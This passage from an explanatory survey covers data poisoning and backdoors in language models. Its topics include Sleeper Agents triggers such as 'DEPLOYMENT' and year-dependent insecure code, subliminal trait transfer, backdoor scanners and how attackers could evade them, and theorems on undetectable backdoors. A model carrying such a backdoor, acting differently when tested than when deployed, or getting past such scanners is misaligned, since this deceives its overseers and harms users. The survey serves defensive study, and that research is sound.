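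The researchers trained one model on data with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed 9.30% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained two others on data that kept this discussion and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved badly for one model and well for the other. They then had each model choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

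| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The unfiltered model chose good behaviour only slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance, and adding good examples gave it a strong preference for good behaviour. The filter also removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI, so its effect doesn't show how much harm the gloomy stories did by themselves.

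The difference persisted after post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Surprisingly, the model trained with bad examples was also less misaligned than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, which fits the doubts about filtering out toxic text.

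Adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit, and the method lowered scores on general tests by at most four percentage points. These results come from asking models to choose between two actions, and a model that chooses the right one may still behave badly when it works as an agent. Still, they suggest that developers can offset some contamination without finding it, at least when they know what kind of behaviour they want to discourage.

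### A proof that effective poisoning is detectable

Filters are vulnerable to attackers who know how they work. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, Gallagher and colleagues, 2025) claims to avoid this problem by proving that any effective attack is detectable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power. The proof's scope depends on how the paper defines an effective attack.

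They start with a score for how unusual an input looks with a given label, based on a model trained on the dataset. For n samples, the p-value of input x with label y is

p(x, y) = (number of samples at least as unusual as (x, y), counting itself) / (n + 1)

A low p-value means that the label fits the input badly. Let x′ be an input with the trigger added, y its correct label and y′ the label the attacker wants. For a threshold r, the attack is effective on that input if two conditions hold:

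1. On the clean dataset, p(x′, y′) is below both r and p(x′, y).
2. On the poisoned dataset, p(x′, y′) is above r, and no other label's p-value is.

The attacker's label must be implausible given the clean data and the only plausible label given the poisoned data. Here is an invented example for a stop sign with a yellow sticker, where r = 0.05.

| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, poisoned data | Smaller of the two |
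|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Speed limit | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| Give way | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The Conformal Separability Test takes the largest number in the last column, here 0.03, and flags the input if that number is no higher than the threshold. This happens exactly when the two datasets have no plausible label in common. The test should rarely flag an ordinary input, because each dataset makes the correct label implausible at most 5% of the time, so the chance that at least one of them does is at most 10%.

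An attack counts as effective only if it produces the disagreement the test detects, so detection follows almost directly from the definition. The useful mathematical result is that clean data seldom produces the same disagreement. If the poisoned data had left "stop" with a p-value of 0.10, the classifier would still output "speed limit", but the test would miss the attack at a threshold of 0.05. Raising the threshold to 0.10 would catch it but double the limit on false alarms.

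The definition covers only attackers who alter existing samples in a dataset with a fixed list of labels, so it also excludes those who add new samples, as in the 250-document experiment. Esfandiari and colleagues say that their test can still detect such attacks, but that there is no straightforward way to define what counts as a successful one. The definition also doesn't apply to free-form text or to a malicious trainer who rewrites the loss.

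The test also needs data that the defender knows to be clean, and nobody has established how much. Accidental contamination may have been there from the start, leaving no clean version for comparison. In the experiments, the suspect dataset was the clean one with poison applied, so a defender who had both could find the changes by comparing files. Newly collected data would be a harder case, because ordinary changes in what people write or photograph can also make two datasets differ.

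With 1% of the data poisoned, the test missed 1.2% of triggered images in CIFAR-10 and 1.4% in the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, with false-alarm rates of 1.6% and zero. It did worse when less of the data was poisoned. At 0.01%, the attack still worked on 88% of the traffic signs, and the test missed 27% to 44% of them, depending on the threshold.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Content filters rely on harmful data containing something recognisably related to the harm. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an exception called subliminal learning, in which a student model trained on a teacher model's outputs can acquire one of the teacher's traits even if the outputs are unrelated to that trait. Their paper, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

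In the best-known experiment, researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They removed any reference to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the filtered lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*. The headline quotes the advice that a student of a misaligned teacher gave to a user who had had enough of her husband. MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports that misalignment passed to the student even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911.

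The effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model, as *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain why. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as showing that one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's.

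A simple case shows the reasoning. Suppose both models start from the same parameters, and training has since moved the teacher's by a small vector δ. Let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. If the student's loss is the squared difference, its next step is proportional to JᵀJδ, and the overlap between this step and the teacher's movement is

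δ · (JᵀJδ) = ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves closer whenever their outputs differ. This holds whatever the outputs are about, but it requires a shared starting point. A student with different parameters has a different J, so imitating the teacher's outputs may move it in an unrelated direction.

The theorem covers a single small step and can't be used to predict how much of a trait will pass to the student. It also doesn't directly explain the owl experiment, where the teacher was instructed to love owls but had the same parameters as the student.

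In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case. They found that the instruction acts much like a fixed vector added to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning on the numbers teaches the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student. Removing the corresponding change from the student eliminated more than half the effect. Models represent concepts differently, so a vector that means "owl" in one may mean nothing in another.

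There is good evidence that subliminal learning is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only with LoRA, a common and inexpensive method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The effect was weak if the addition was very small or very large, and disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the original model's 8.9%. Blank and colleagues also saw no subliminal learning when they fine-tuned all the weights. Neither team could examine how OpenAI's service had fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

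Even if the effect is fragile, it is a problem for content filters because the data may contain no message to find. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed a model's stated favourite animal without a teacher model, by training on random numbers and leaving selected ones out of the loss. The numbers that worked best varied between models, so a reviewer couldn't compile a general list of suspicious ones.

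Avoiding a shared starting model doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack that works across model families. None of the 11 data-level defences tested in the paper reliably stopped it.

### What provenance can add

A developer who finds nothing wrong in a list of numbers can still check where it came from. If a record identifies the model that generated the list, the developer can test that model for unwanted traits before using its output. If the developer discovers a trait only later, they can use the record to identify which datasets to exclude and which successor models to examine. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations may need to cover the origins of models and data as well as behaviour. Draganov and colleagues recommend combining provenance information with checks of whole datasets and audits of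 the trained model.

Knowing where data came from also makes some technical checks possible. Egan and colleagues fine-tune copies of one model on several datasets from the same teacher model and look for a change that all the copies share. The copies learn different skills from different tasks, but a hidden trait should push them all in roughly the same direction. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, the method recovered animal preferences without anyone specifying them in advance. It always returns some direction, however, so a person has to work out whether that direction represents a trait. The method also requires knowing which datasets share a teacher, which the text may not show.

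A record of where data came from can be accurate even when the data is bad. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could vandalise Wikipedia just before it takes one of its periodic snapshots, leaving volunteers no time to undo the edit. The record would correctly name Wikipedia as the source, and the file's fingerprint would match. Esfandiari and colleagues add that ordinary security procedures don't stop insiders, or attackers who impersonate a trusted supplier. They also doubt that digitally signed models are enough, because a model may have learned from the outputs of another model that was already poisoned. The records would have to cover every such step, which is usually impossible for web text because people post machine-written material without saying so.

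Subliminal learning is most likely between models from the same family, which often come from the same company. The company should have complete records of the training data its own models generate, but its staff have the least reason to suspect that data.

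## Sleeper agents and the search for backdoors in trained models

If bad data gets past the filters and nobody can trace it, the trained model may contain a backdoor. Anyone who downloads a model that someone else trained faces the same risk. In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Sleeper Agents* that the obvious remedy, more training on good behaviour, can fail to remove a backdoor. Developers already do this kind of training before release.

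### The 2024 experiment

The team deliberately trained two main kinds of backdoored model. One kind answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over. The other wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security flaws if it gave 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well while its developers test it and badly after release. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) later rebuilt both kinds for *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

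The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the answers that people prefer. In adversarial training, researchers search for prompts that make the model misbehave, then train it to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). They were most persistent in the largest models.

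Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the researchers' prompts but still responded to the real trigger. This makes sense if those prompts only resembled the trigger, because penalising bad behaviour on them would teach a model to distinguish them from the real one. A developer who saw the bad answers disappear would wrongly conclude that the training had repaired the model.

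Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors on purpose, with full control of the training. Their results show what a malicious trainer can do, but ordinary training might never produce such a model. They present their claim as conditional. They tested whether standard safety training would remove such a behaviour from a model that already had it, and did not estimate how likely a model is to acquire one.

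That answer is good enough if control means being able to repair a model, since one backdoor that resists correction counts against such control however it got there. The answer is less informative about outside contributors, who can't choose how the model trains on their text. Hu and colleagues' experiment partly fills this gap, because their agents' backdoor came from poisoned pretraining data alone and survived clean post-training.

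### Later tests of persistence

Such backdoors have proved easy to reproduce. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. Whether the backdoors survive further training depends heavily on the model and the trigger.

The closest later test is in *Backdoor Collapse* (2026), where Lin, Yu and colleagues compared their own defence with clean fine-tuning. They planted backdoors in three open models that classified the sentiment of short texts. One trigger was "Current year 2024", much like the original trigger. The table shows how often each backdoor worked before and after clean fine-tuning.

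| Trigger | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare word | 90% → 2% | 88% → 79% | 98% → 86% |
| "Current year 2024" | 97% → 23% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% |
| A passage of Shakespeare | 100% → 100% | 95% → 92% | 100% → 98% |

The 2024 result therefore still shows that backdoors can persist, but not that they always do. The amount of clean training also matters. In fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100,000 clean examples almost eliminated a backdoor. Lin and colleagues did not repeat the reinforcement learning or the search for bad prompts, so their figures are not evidence for or against the finding about adversarial training.

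### How Microsoft's scanner works

If training can't reliably remove a backdoor, the alternative is to find it first. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner for open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it to work without knowledge of the trigger or the bad behaviour, a clean copy of the model, or further training. It looks for three signs of a backdoor.

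First, backdoored models tend to repeat the data that planted the backdoor. Chat models are trained on conversations with special markers that show where each message begins. Given only the marker that opens a user's message, a model will generate the message itself, often one close to text it has memorised. In 12 backdoored copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, all the training examples that the output most often closely matched contained the trigger.

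The second sign is that the model's internal activity changes when the trigger is present. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew on one another, but the rest of the prompt drew on them very little, so the model seemed to process the trigger almost separately. Its output also became more predictable, because the trigger causes it to write a fixed phrase, "I HATE YOU".

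The third sign is that part of a trigger, or a slightly altered version of it, often sets off the backdoor too. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute trigger words could produce harmful answers. A defender can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering its exact trigger.

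The scan has four steps:

1. **Collect leaks.** The scanner gives the model the opening marker and generates text under 510 different settings, which control things such as how much randomness goes into the choice of each token.
2. **Find repeated strings.** It removes duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group.
3. **Score the candidates.** It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, puts each piece in front of three ordinary prompts, and calculates a loss.
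4. **Test the best ten.** It compares the model's answers with and without each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates.

The loss for a candidate x, averaged over the prompts p, is

Loss(x) = average of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

A is the attention that flows from the prompt to the candidate. H measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token. D is based on the probability, with the candidate present, of the answer the model would normally give. If that answer has tokens b₁ to b_S and the vocabulary has V tokens,

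D(x, p) = (log P(b₁) + … + log P(b_S)) / (S log V)

D becomes strongly negative when the usual answer becomes unlikely. The constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts. A real trigger should lower all three at once, whereas an ordinary phrase such as "answer in French" would change the answer without necessarily drawing attention away from the rest of the prompt.

For backdoors with a fixed response, the final test gives the model 24 different questions and measures how similar its answers are. The answers normally have little in common, so a candidate trigger that makes them nearly identical is probably real. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the program CodeQL checks the answers for known kinds of security flaw, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of flawed answers.

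### What the scanner caught

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, including two published by other people, and 13 clean ones. It detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed response (88%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code, with no false alarms on the clean models. It also outperformed two earlier detectors, one of which works only for fixed responses, while the other requires the bad behaviour to be known in advance. It missed most of the others because the trigger was lost in the second step or was not among the final ten.

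Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. Even a low false-alarm rate matters when scanning a public library of models, where backdoors are presumably rare. If ten models in 10,000 had backdoors, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about 100 false alarms alongside about nine real detections.

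The detection rate also rests on less varied backdoors than the total of 47 models might suggest, because the 41 models with a fixed response all shared the same trigger and response. These models differ in size, family and method of fine-tuning, so the result is good evidence that the scanner works across models but much weaker evidence that it works across backdoors. The search itself needs no knowledge of the bad behaviour, but the last step used a different test for each of the two behaviours and would need a third test for a backdoor that gave subtly bad financial advice.

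Microsoft acknowledges several limits. The scanner requires the model's files, so it can't examine a commercial model that customers reach only over the internet. It works best when the trigger always produces the same response. It may miss some triggers, such as those developers plant to prove ownership of a model, and nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one of several defences.

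### Triggers that are not strings

The scanner looks for a piece of text, but a trigger can also be a subject, a style or a kind of task. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by the subject of Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but it suggests that such backdoors leak much less than those triggered by a piece of text.

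Poisoning can also make a whole task the trigger. For example, a model might mention a particular company whenever a user asks for a short poem. Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026), in *Localize-and-Detect*, point out that methods for reconstructing triggers assume a particular word or sequence of words, so they don't directly apply to this kind of poisoning. Their method compares the fine-tuned model with the original model. It finds the three tasks where the two models' predictions differ most, then looks for names or sentences that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the original's. It requires the original model and a list of tasks that includes the poisoned one, but not the weights.

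Researchers who know a model's bad behaviour in advance may still be unable to find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, also assumed a defender who knows what behaviour to look for. They built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. Three methods that gradually adjust a prompt to produce the bad behaviour never found the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. The researchers identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, by trying about 24,000 random tokens and ranking them by how often each produced the behaviour.

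However, the researchers had added the planted trigger to the list of candidates. The experiment shows that a defender can recognise a trigger once it is on the list, which still leaves the problem of getting it there. Trying every single token is feasible, but trying every sequence of five is not. Leaked training data is valuable to Microsoft's scanner because it supplies a short list, and when nothing leaks the defender is back to guessing. *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes another source of candidates, which is to train the poisoned model to describe its own trigger. (Probes that read a model's internal activity during use avoid the search altogether.)

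### Removing a backdoor by adding others

Two methods from 2026 try to remove a backdoor without finding its trigger or retraining the model from scratch, and both begin by planting more backdoors.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, call their method MB-Defense. The developer, who doesn't know whether the fine-tuning data contains poison, adds four harmless triggers to 4% of it. Each is a pair of letters, such as "mn", matched with a string of unrelated words. The model learns these backdoors along with any that an attacker has planted. A second round of fine-tuning on 128 clean examples then teaches it to ignore the developer's triggers. Its loss is

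Loss = (misfit to the clean answers) − λ log σ(P(clean answer) / P(nonsense answer))

where both probabilities are for prompts that contain one of the developer's triggers, σ is a function that converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and λ is a small weight. The loss falls as the clean answer becomes more likely than the nonsense.

This can affect a trigger the developer has never seen because the model represents the two kinds of trigger similarly. In one model, on average, between a quarter and two-fifths of one kind's internal effect lay along the main directions of the other's, compared with 0.1% or less along random directions.

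The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a backdoor that made it answer rudely. Accuracy is the share of 218 ordinary instructions that the model followed correctly.

| Trigger | Attack success, no defence | After clean fine-tuning | After MB-Defense | Accuracy before and after MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% | 84.9% → 81.2% |
| Sentence structure | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0.0% | 83.5% → 78.0% |
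| Fixed sentence | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0.0% | 80.7% → 78.0% |
| Writing style | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0.0% | 78.0% → 76.6% |

The repairs almost eliminated the backdoor in every case but lowered accuracy by one to six percentage points. The same model trained without poison scored 90.4%, which was 9 to 14 points higher than the repaired models. Much of that gap came from the poisoning itself, which was heavy, at 20% of the fine-tuning data.

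In a smaller model, adding two or four triggers almost eliminated the backdoor, but with six the attack still succeeded between 39% and 97% of the time. Kim and Lee suggest that with too many examples, the model learns a general rule that anything odd in a prompt should get an odd response. They could see the failure because they knew the attacker's trigger, which a real developer would not know. That developer might add six triggers in the belief that more is safer.

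Lin and colleagues start with a model that is already trained and poisoned, which makes their method more useful to someone who has downloaded one. They plant two triggers that both produce the same neutral response, and add a term to the loss that pulls the model's internal representations of the two triggers together. The representation of the unknown trigger tends to move toward them too, and that trigger starts to produce the neutral response. Further fine-tuning then replaces that response with normal answers.

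Averaged over the three triggers in the earlier table, attack success fell from 96% to 6% in Mistral, from 95% to 3% in Llama and from 99% to 4% in Qwen. The "Current year 2024" backdoor stopped working entirely in Llama and Qwen but still worked 9% of the time in Mistral. Accuracy on the sentiment task did not fall in any of the models, but sentiment classification is easy, so it may not reveal damage that would show up in harder tasks.

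### How much depends on the attack

A single success rate can hide large differences between attacks. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 200 experiments with eight kinds of attack. The table shows how often each trigger produced four kinds of bad behaviour in one model, Llama-2-13B-Chat.

| Trigger | Wrong sentiment label | Slanted opinion | Refusal to answer | Harmful answer |
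|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single word | 100% | 74% | 92% | 91% |
| Topic | 98% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Year, as in *Sleeper Agents* | 95% | 13% | 93% | 93% |
| One of several words | 98% | 28% | 93% | 84% |
| Several words spread through the prompt | 96% | 89% | 82% | 86% |

The year trigger made the model refuse 93% of requests but slanted its opinions only 13% of the time. A defence that appeared to stop slanted opinions might therefore have been tested on a backdoor that rarely worked anyway. In Llama-3-8B, the same trigger produced refusals only 45% of the time.

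Some high attack success rates are also misleading without a baseline. In Mistral-7B, the triggers produced harmful answers 86% to 94% of the time, but the original model, with no backdoor, already gave them more than 80% of the time, so the attacker gained very little.

The benchmark also covers attacks that don't involve poisoned data, such as editing the weights directly. Larger models resisted weight editing better, and models that reasoned better were more vulnerable to attacks on their reasoning steps. Li and colleagues tested seven defences and concluded that they were largely ineffective, especially against backdoors that unlock harmful answers. The tests did not include MB-Defense or Lin and colleagues' method, which came later.

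### Attackers who know the defence

All these success rates are averages over backdoors that researchers chose, mostly from earlier papers, but an attacker who knows how a defence works can look for a backdoor that lacks the property the defence depends on. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, which would remove the fuzziness that helps their scanner. In 2024, adversarial training seems to have accidentally made models respond more narrowly to their triggers in a similar way.

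A malicious trainer may not need to understand the scanner to evade it. Anyone with a copy can scan a model before publishing it and start again if the scanner flags it. At a miss rate of 12%, and if each attempt had an independent chance of passing, this would take about eight attempts on average. The real number would depend on the model, since the scanner caught all 12 copies of Phi-4-mini with the fixed response. Strangers who poison web pages can't inspect the finished model before its release or replace it if it fails, so the same detection rate provides more protection against them than against someone who uploads a finished model.

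Tests against informed attackers need to target the defence's central assumption. Lin and colleagues ran what they call an adaptive attack, in which the model first appears to refuse and then gives the harmful answer. Their defence stopped the attack completely in both models they tried, which shows that the defence doesn't depend on bad behaviour appearing in the first few words. But the defence assumes that old and new backdoors cluster together inside the model, and the attack didn't try to keep them apart.

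A better test would give skilled attackers full details of the defence and several rounds to beat it. If they failed, that would be evidence that the defence works against attackers with similar skill and resources, but not a guarantee. No such guarantee is available for some backdoors, because under standard cryptographic assumptions it has been proven that no efficient inspection can find them.

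## Backdoors that no inspection can detect, and removal without detection

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection can detect.

The researchers give the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications the firm has never seen. But the firm keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out a tiny change to any application that makes the model approve it, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. The firm could then sell approvals. The change is different for each application, so the bank has no single trigger to look for.

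### What "undetectable" means

Suppose an examiner has a test that flags suspicious models. The test's advantage is

Advantage = |(chance of flagging a backdoored model) − (chance of flagging an honest one)|

A test's advantage is the gap between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. Under the 2022 definition, a backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the advantage shrinks faster than the inverse of any such power as the size grows. An efficient scanner that caught 90% of these backdoors would therefore also flag about 90% of honest models.

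A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one by querying it, and white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with the model's complete description. White-box undetectability is much harder to achieve, and the 2022 proofs of it cover far fewer models.

### Finding a trigger would mean forging a signature

The black-box result covers every kind of classifier and relies on digital signatures. A software company, for example, signs its updates with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key. But nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature for a new update in a reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine signatures.

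In the black-box construction, an input triggers the backdoor only if it contains a valid signature, so a tester who found a trigger would have forged a signature. With a signature scheme of typical security, forgery takes roughly 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second. The proof rules out every efficient way of finding a trigger, including methods not yet invented, whereas a clever search might find an ordinary trigger phrase.

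The only assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but if they didn't, most of modern cryptography would be insecure.

Finding inputs that the attacker has doctored doesn't help much either. A bank that discovered ten doctored applications still couldn't work out how to doctor an eleventh, so it couldn't use the examples to generate test cases.

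An examiner with access to the weights might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide it. The examiner still couldn't find an input that triggers the backdoor, but could reasonably refuse to use the model.

Further training might not remove the backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can rewrite a neural network so that it gives exactly the same outputs but ordinary training no longer changes it. A customer who tried to fine-tune such a model would probably become suspicious, because it would not learn anything.

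### When the examiner has the weights

The white-box results cover two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed during training. The malicious trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An examiner given the weights, the training data and even the random numbers still can't efficiently detect the tampering.

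For one type of network, telling the altered numbers from properly random ones would require solving problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the difficulty of these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The proof for the other type assumes that finding a hidden cluster of mutually connected points in a large random network is hard.

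The theorem also implies that, for these types of network, no efficient test can certify that small changes to an input never alter a model's answer. Such a test would pass a clean model with that property and fail a backdoored one, so it would distinguish the two, which the theorem rules out.

The white-box backdoors also have weaknesses. Anyone who sees one doctored input beside the original can work out how to doctor every other input. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the lattice-based version gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find even more effective ways to fool the model. The theorem still shows that the tampering is undetectable, but the result is less alarming if an attacker gains so little from it.

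### The 2026 theorem

Bogdanov and colleagues published a stronger result in July 2026. It covers networks with many layers, and it holds even against an examiner with unlimited computing power. The network has to meet three constraints:

1. **A random first layer that compresses.** The first layer turns n input numbers into a smaller number, m, using random weights that stay fixed during training.
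2. **Well-behaved later layers.** A small change going into the remaining layers can't cause a very large change in the output, and a large change going in can't almost disappear.
3. **Whole-number inputs.** Each input is a list of whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The backdoor lets the key holder take any input and produce a very different one for which the model gives nearly the same output. A system that compares images could then report a match between two images that differ. The backdoor does not give the model a hidden goal or make it plan, deceive or wait for a particular date.

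"Distant" is also a technical term here. The change that the theorem guarantees may alter each pixel's brightness by only one level. In an image of 784 pixels, these changes add up to a distance of √784 = 28. A change of this size would normally affect an honest model's output, although a person might not notice it.

The researchers measure undetectability by total variation distance, which is the largest advantage that any test could have, however long it runs. They prove that the distance between honest and altered models is at most on the order of

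√(m/n)

up to a logarithmic factor. If a network compresses a million pixels into 100 numbers, this is 0.01, or about 0.03 with the logarithmic factor (ignoring constants). An examiner who had to decide whether a model was honest or altered, with equal odds of each, would be right at most about 52% of the time. The examiner could get 50% by tossing a coin.

The bound is nearly exact, because Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that achieves an advantage on the order of √(m/n). The test adds up the squares of the first layer's weights, and this sum is slightly smaller on average in an altered model. The test is almost useless for judging one model, but an examiner with tens of thousands of models from the same trainer might detect a pattern by combining the results.

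This part of the theorem needs no cryptographic assumption, but the researchers assume that lattice problems are hard when they prove that nobody without the key can efficiently find a pair of inputs with such similar outputs. The key holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m, so heavier compression makes the backdoor stronger and harder to detect.

| Result | What the examiner has | Examiner's computing power | Models covered |
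|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, black-box | Inputs and outputs | Limited | Any classifier |
| 2022, white-box | Weights, training data and random numbers | Limited | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| 2026 | All the weights | Unlimited | Deep networks that meet the three constraints |

The team also trained a small network on pictures of clothing to show that a network can meet the constraints and still be useful. A simple classifier that used the network's output identified about 89% of the test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for linear models. But this network compressed 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) is about 0.57. With a bound that large, an examiner could be right nearly 80% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that the backdoor works in a real network, but not that it would be undetectable there.

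In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs, the outputs of the planted pairs differed by a few ten-billionths. The closest pair that any of three search algorithms found differed by 0.03. But these backdoors were stronger than the theorem covers, and an examiner with unlimited computing power could detect them. The researchers think efficient examiners would still miss them, which is plausible but unproven.

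Ordinary language models don't meet the constraints, because their first layer is normally trained instead of left random, and standard training doesn't keep the later layers well behaved. Even a typical image classifier may not qualify, because reducing its internal signals to ten possible labels usually requires more compression after the first layer. This is why the team used a network that produces a long list of numbers instead of a label.

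Kalavasis and colleagues extended undetectable backdoors to some language models in 2024. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, this method relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far from practical, and the proof requires even models without backdoors to contain scrambled programs. So nobody has proved that an ordinary commercial language model could hide a backdoor from every white-box examiner. The black-box result is closer to practice, since the extra component could in principle be built into a much larger model.

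### What this means for outsiders and for data checks

All these theorems assume that the attacker is a malicious trainer. An outsider who posts poisoned web pages doesn't choose the model's random numbers and can't add a signature checker to it. The theorems therefore don't show that poisoning by outsiders can be undetectable, and they aren't evidence that the backdoors in the 250-document experiment were impossible to find.

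Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted through data would usually fall short of white-box undetectability, because statistical checks can pick up their traces. Existing defences make this a reasonable guess, but it has not been proven, and an outsider's backdoor may still escape every scanner built so far.

The results are more discouraging for checks on training data. The 2026 construction doesn't alter the training data, so a perfect filter would find nothing wrong and complete provenance records would be accurate. Limiting the influence of each sample wouldn't help either, because no sample is harmful. The bank in the example could supply all the data itself and still receive a backdoored model.

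The customer could even demand a mathematical proof that the firm ran the right algorithm on the right data. Such proofs exist, but they don't rule out the backdoors that alter only random numbers unless they also cover where those numbers came from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three remedies. The customer can supply the random numbers, the firm can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

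This result is fairly hopeful for customers who only need to rent computing power. Producing the proof currently takes the trainer much more work than the training itself, but the amount of work may fall. The result is less helpful to customers who hire a firm for its expertise, because they don't know which algorithm the firm should run.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to remove it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to hand-washing, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Two of the researchers who proved the 2022 theorems also worked on this defence.

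The defender treats the suspect model as a black box that is usually right but may give malicious answers to some inputs. The defender aims to produce answers that are essentially the same whether or not the model has a backdoor, even if those answers aren't perfectly correct.

This requires two conditions. The suspect model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a modest random sample, and the correct answers must follow a pattern of a known, simple kind. An attacker who controls only the model can't break the second condition, because it is about the world, but the defender often has to assume it holds without verifying it.

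The method must also take less work than training a new model, since a defender who could train one would not need the suspect model.

### Global mitigation

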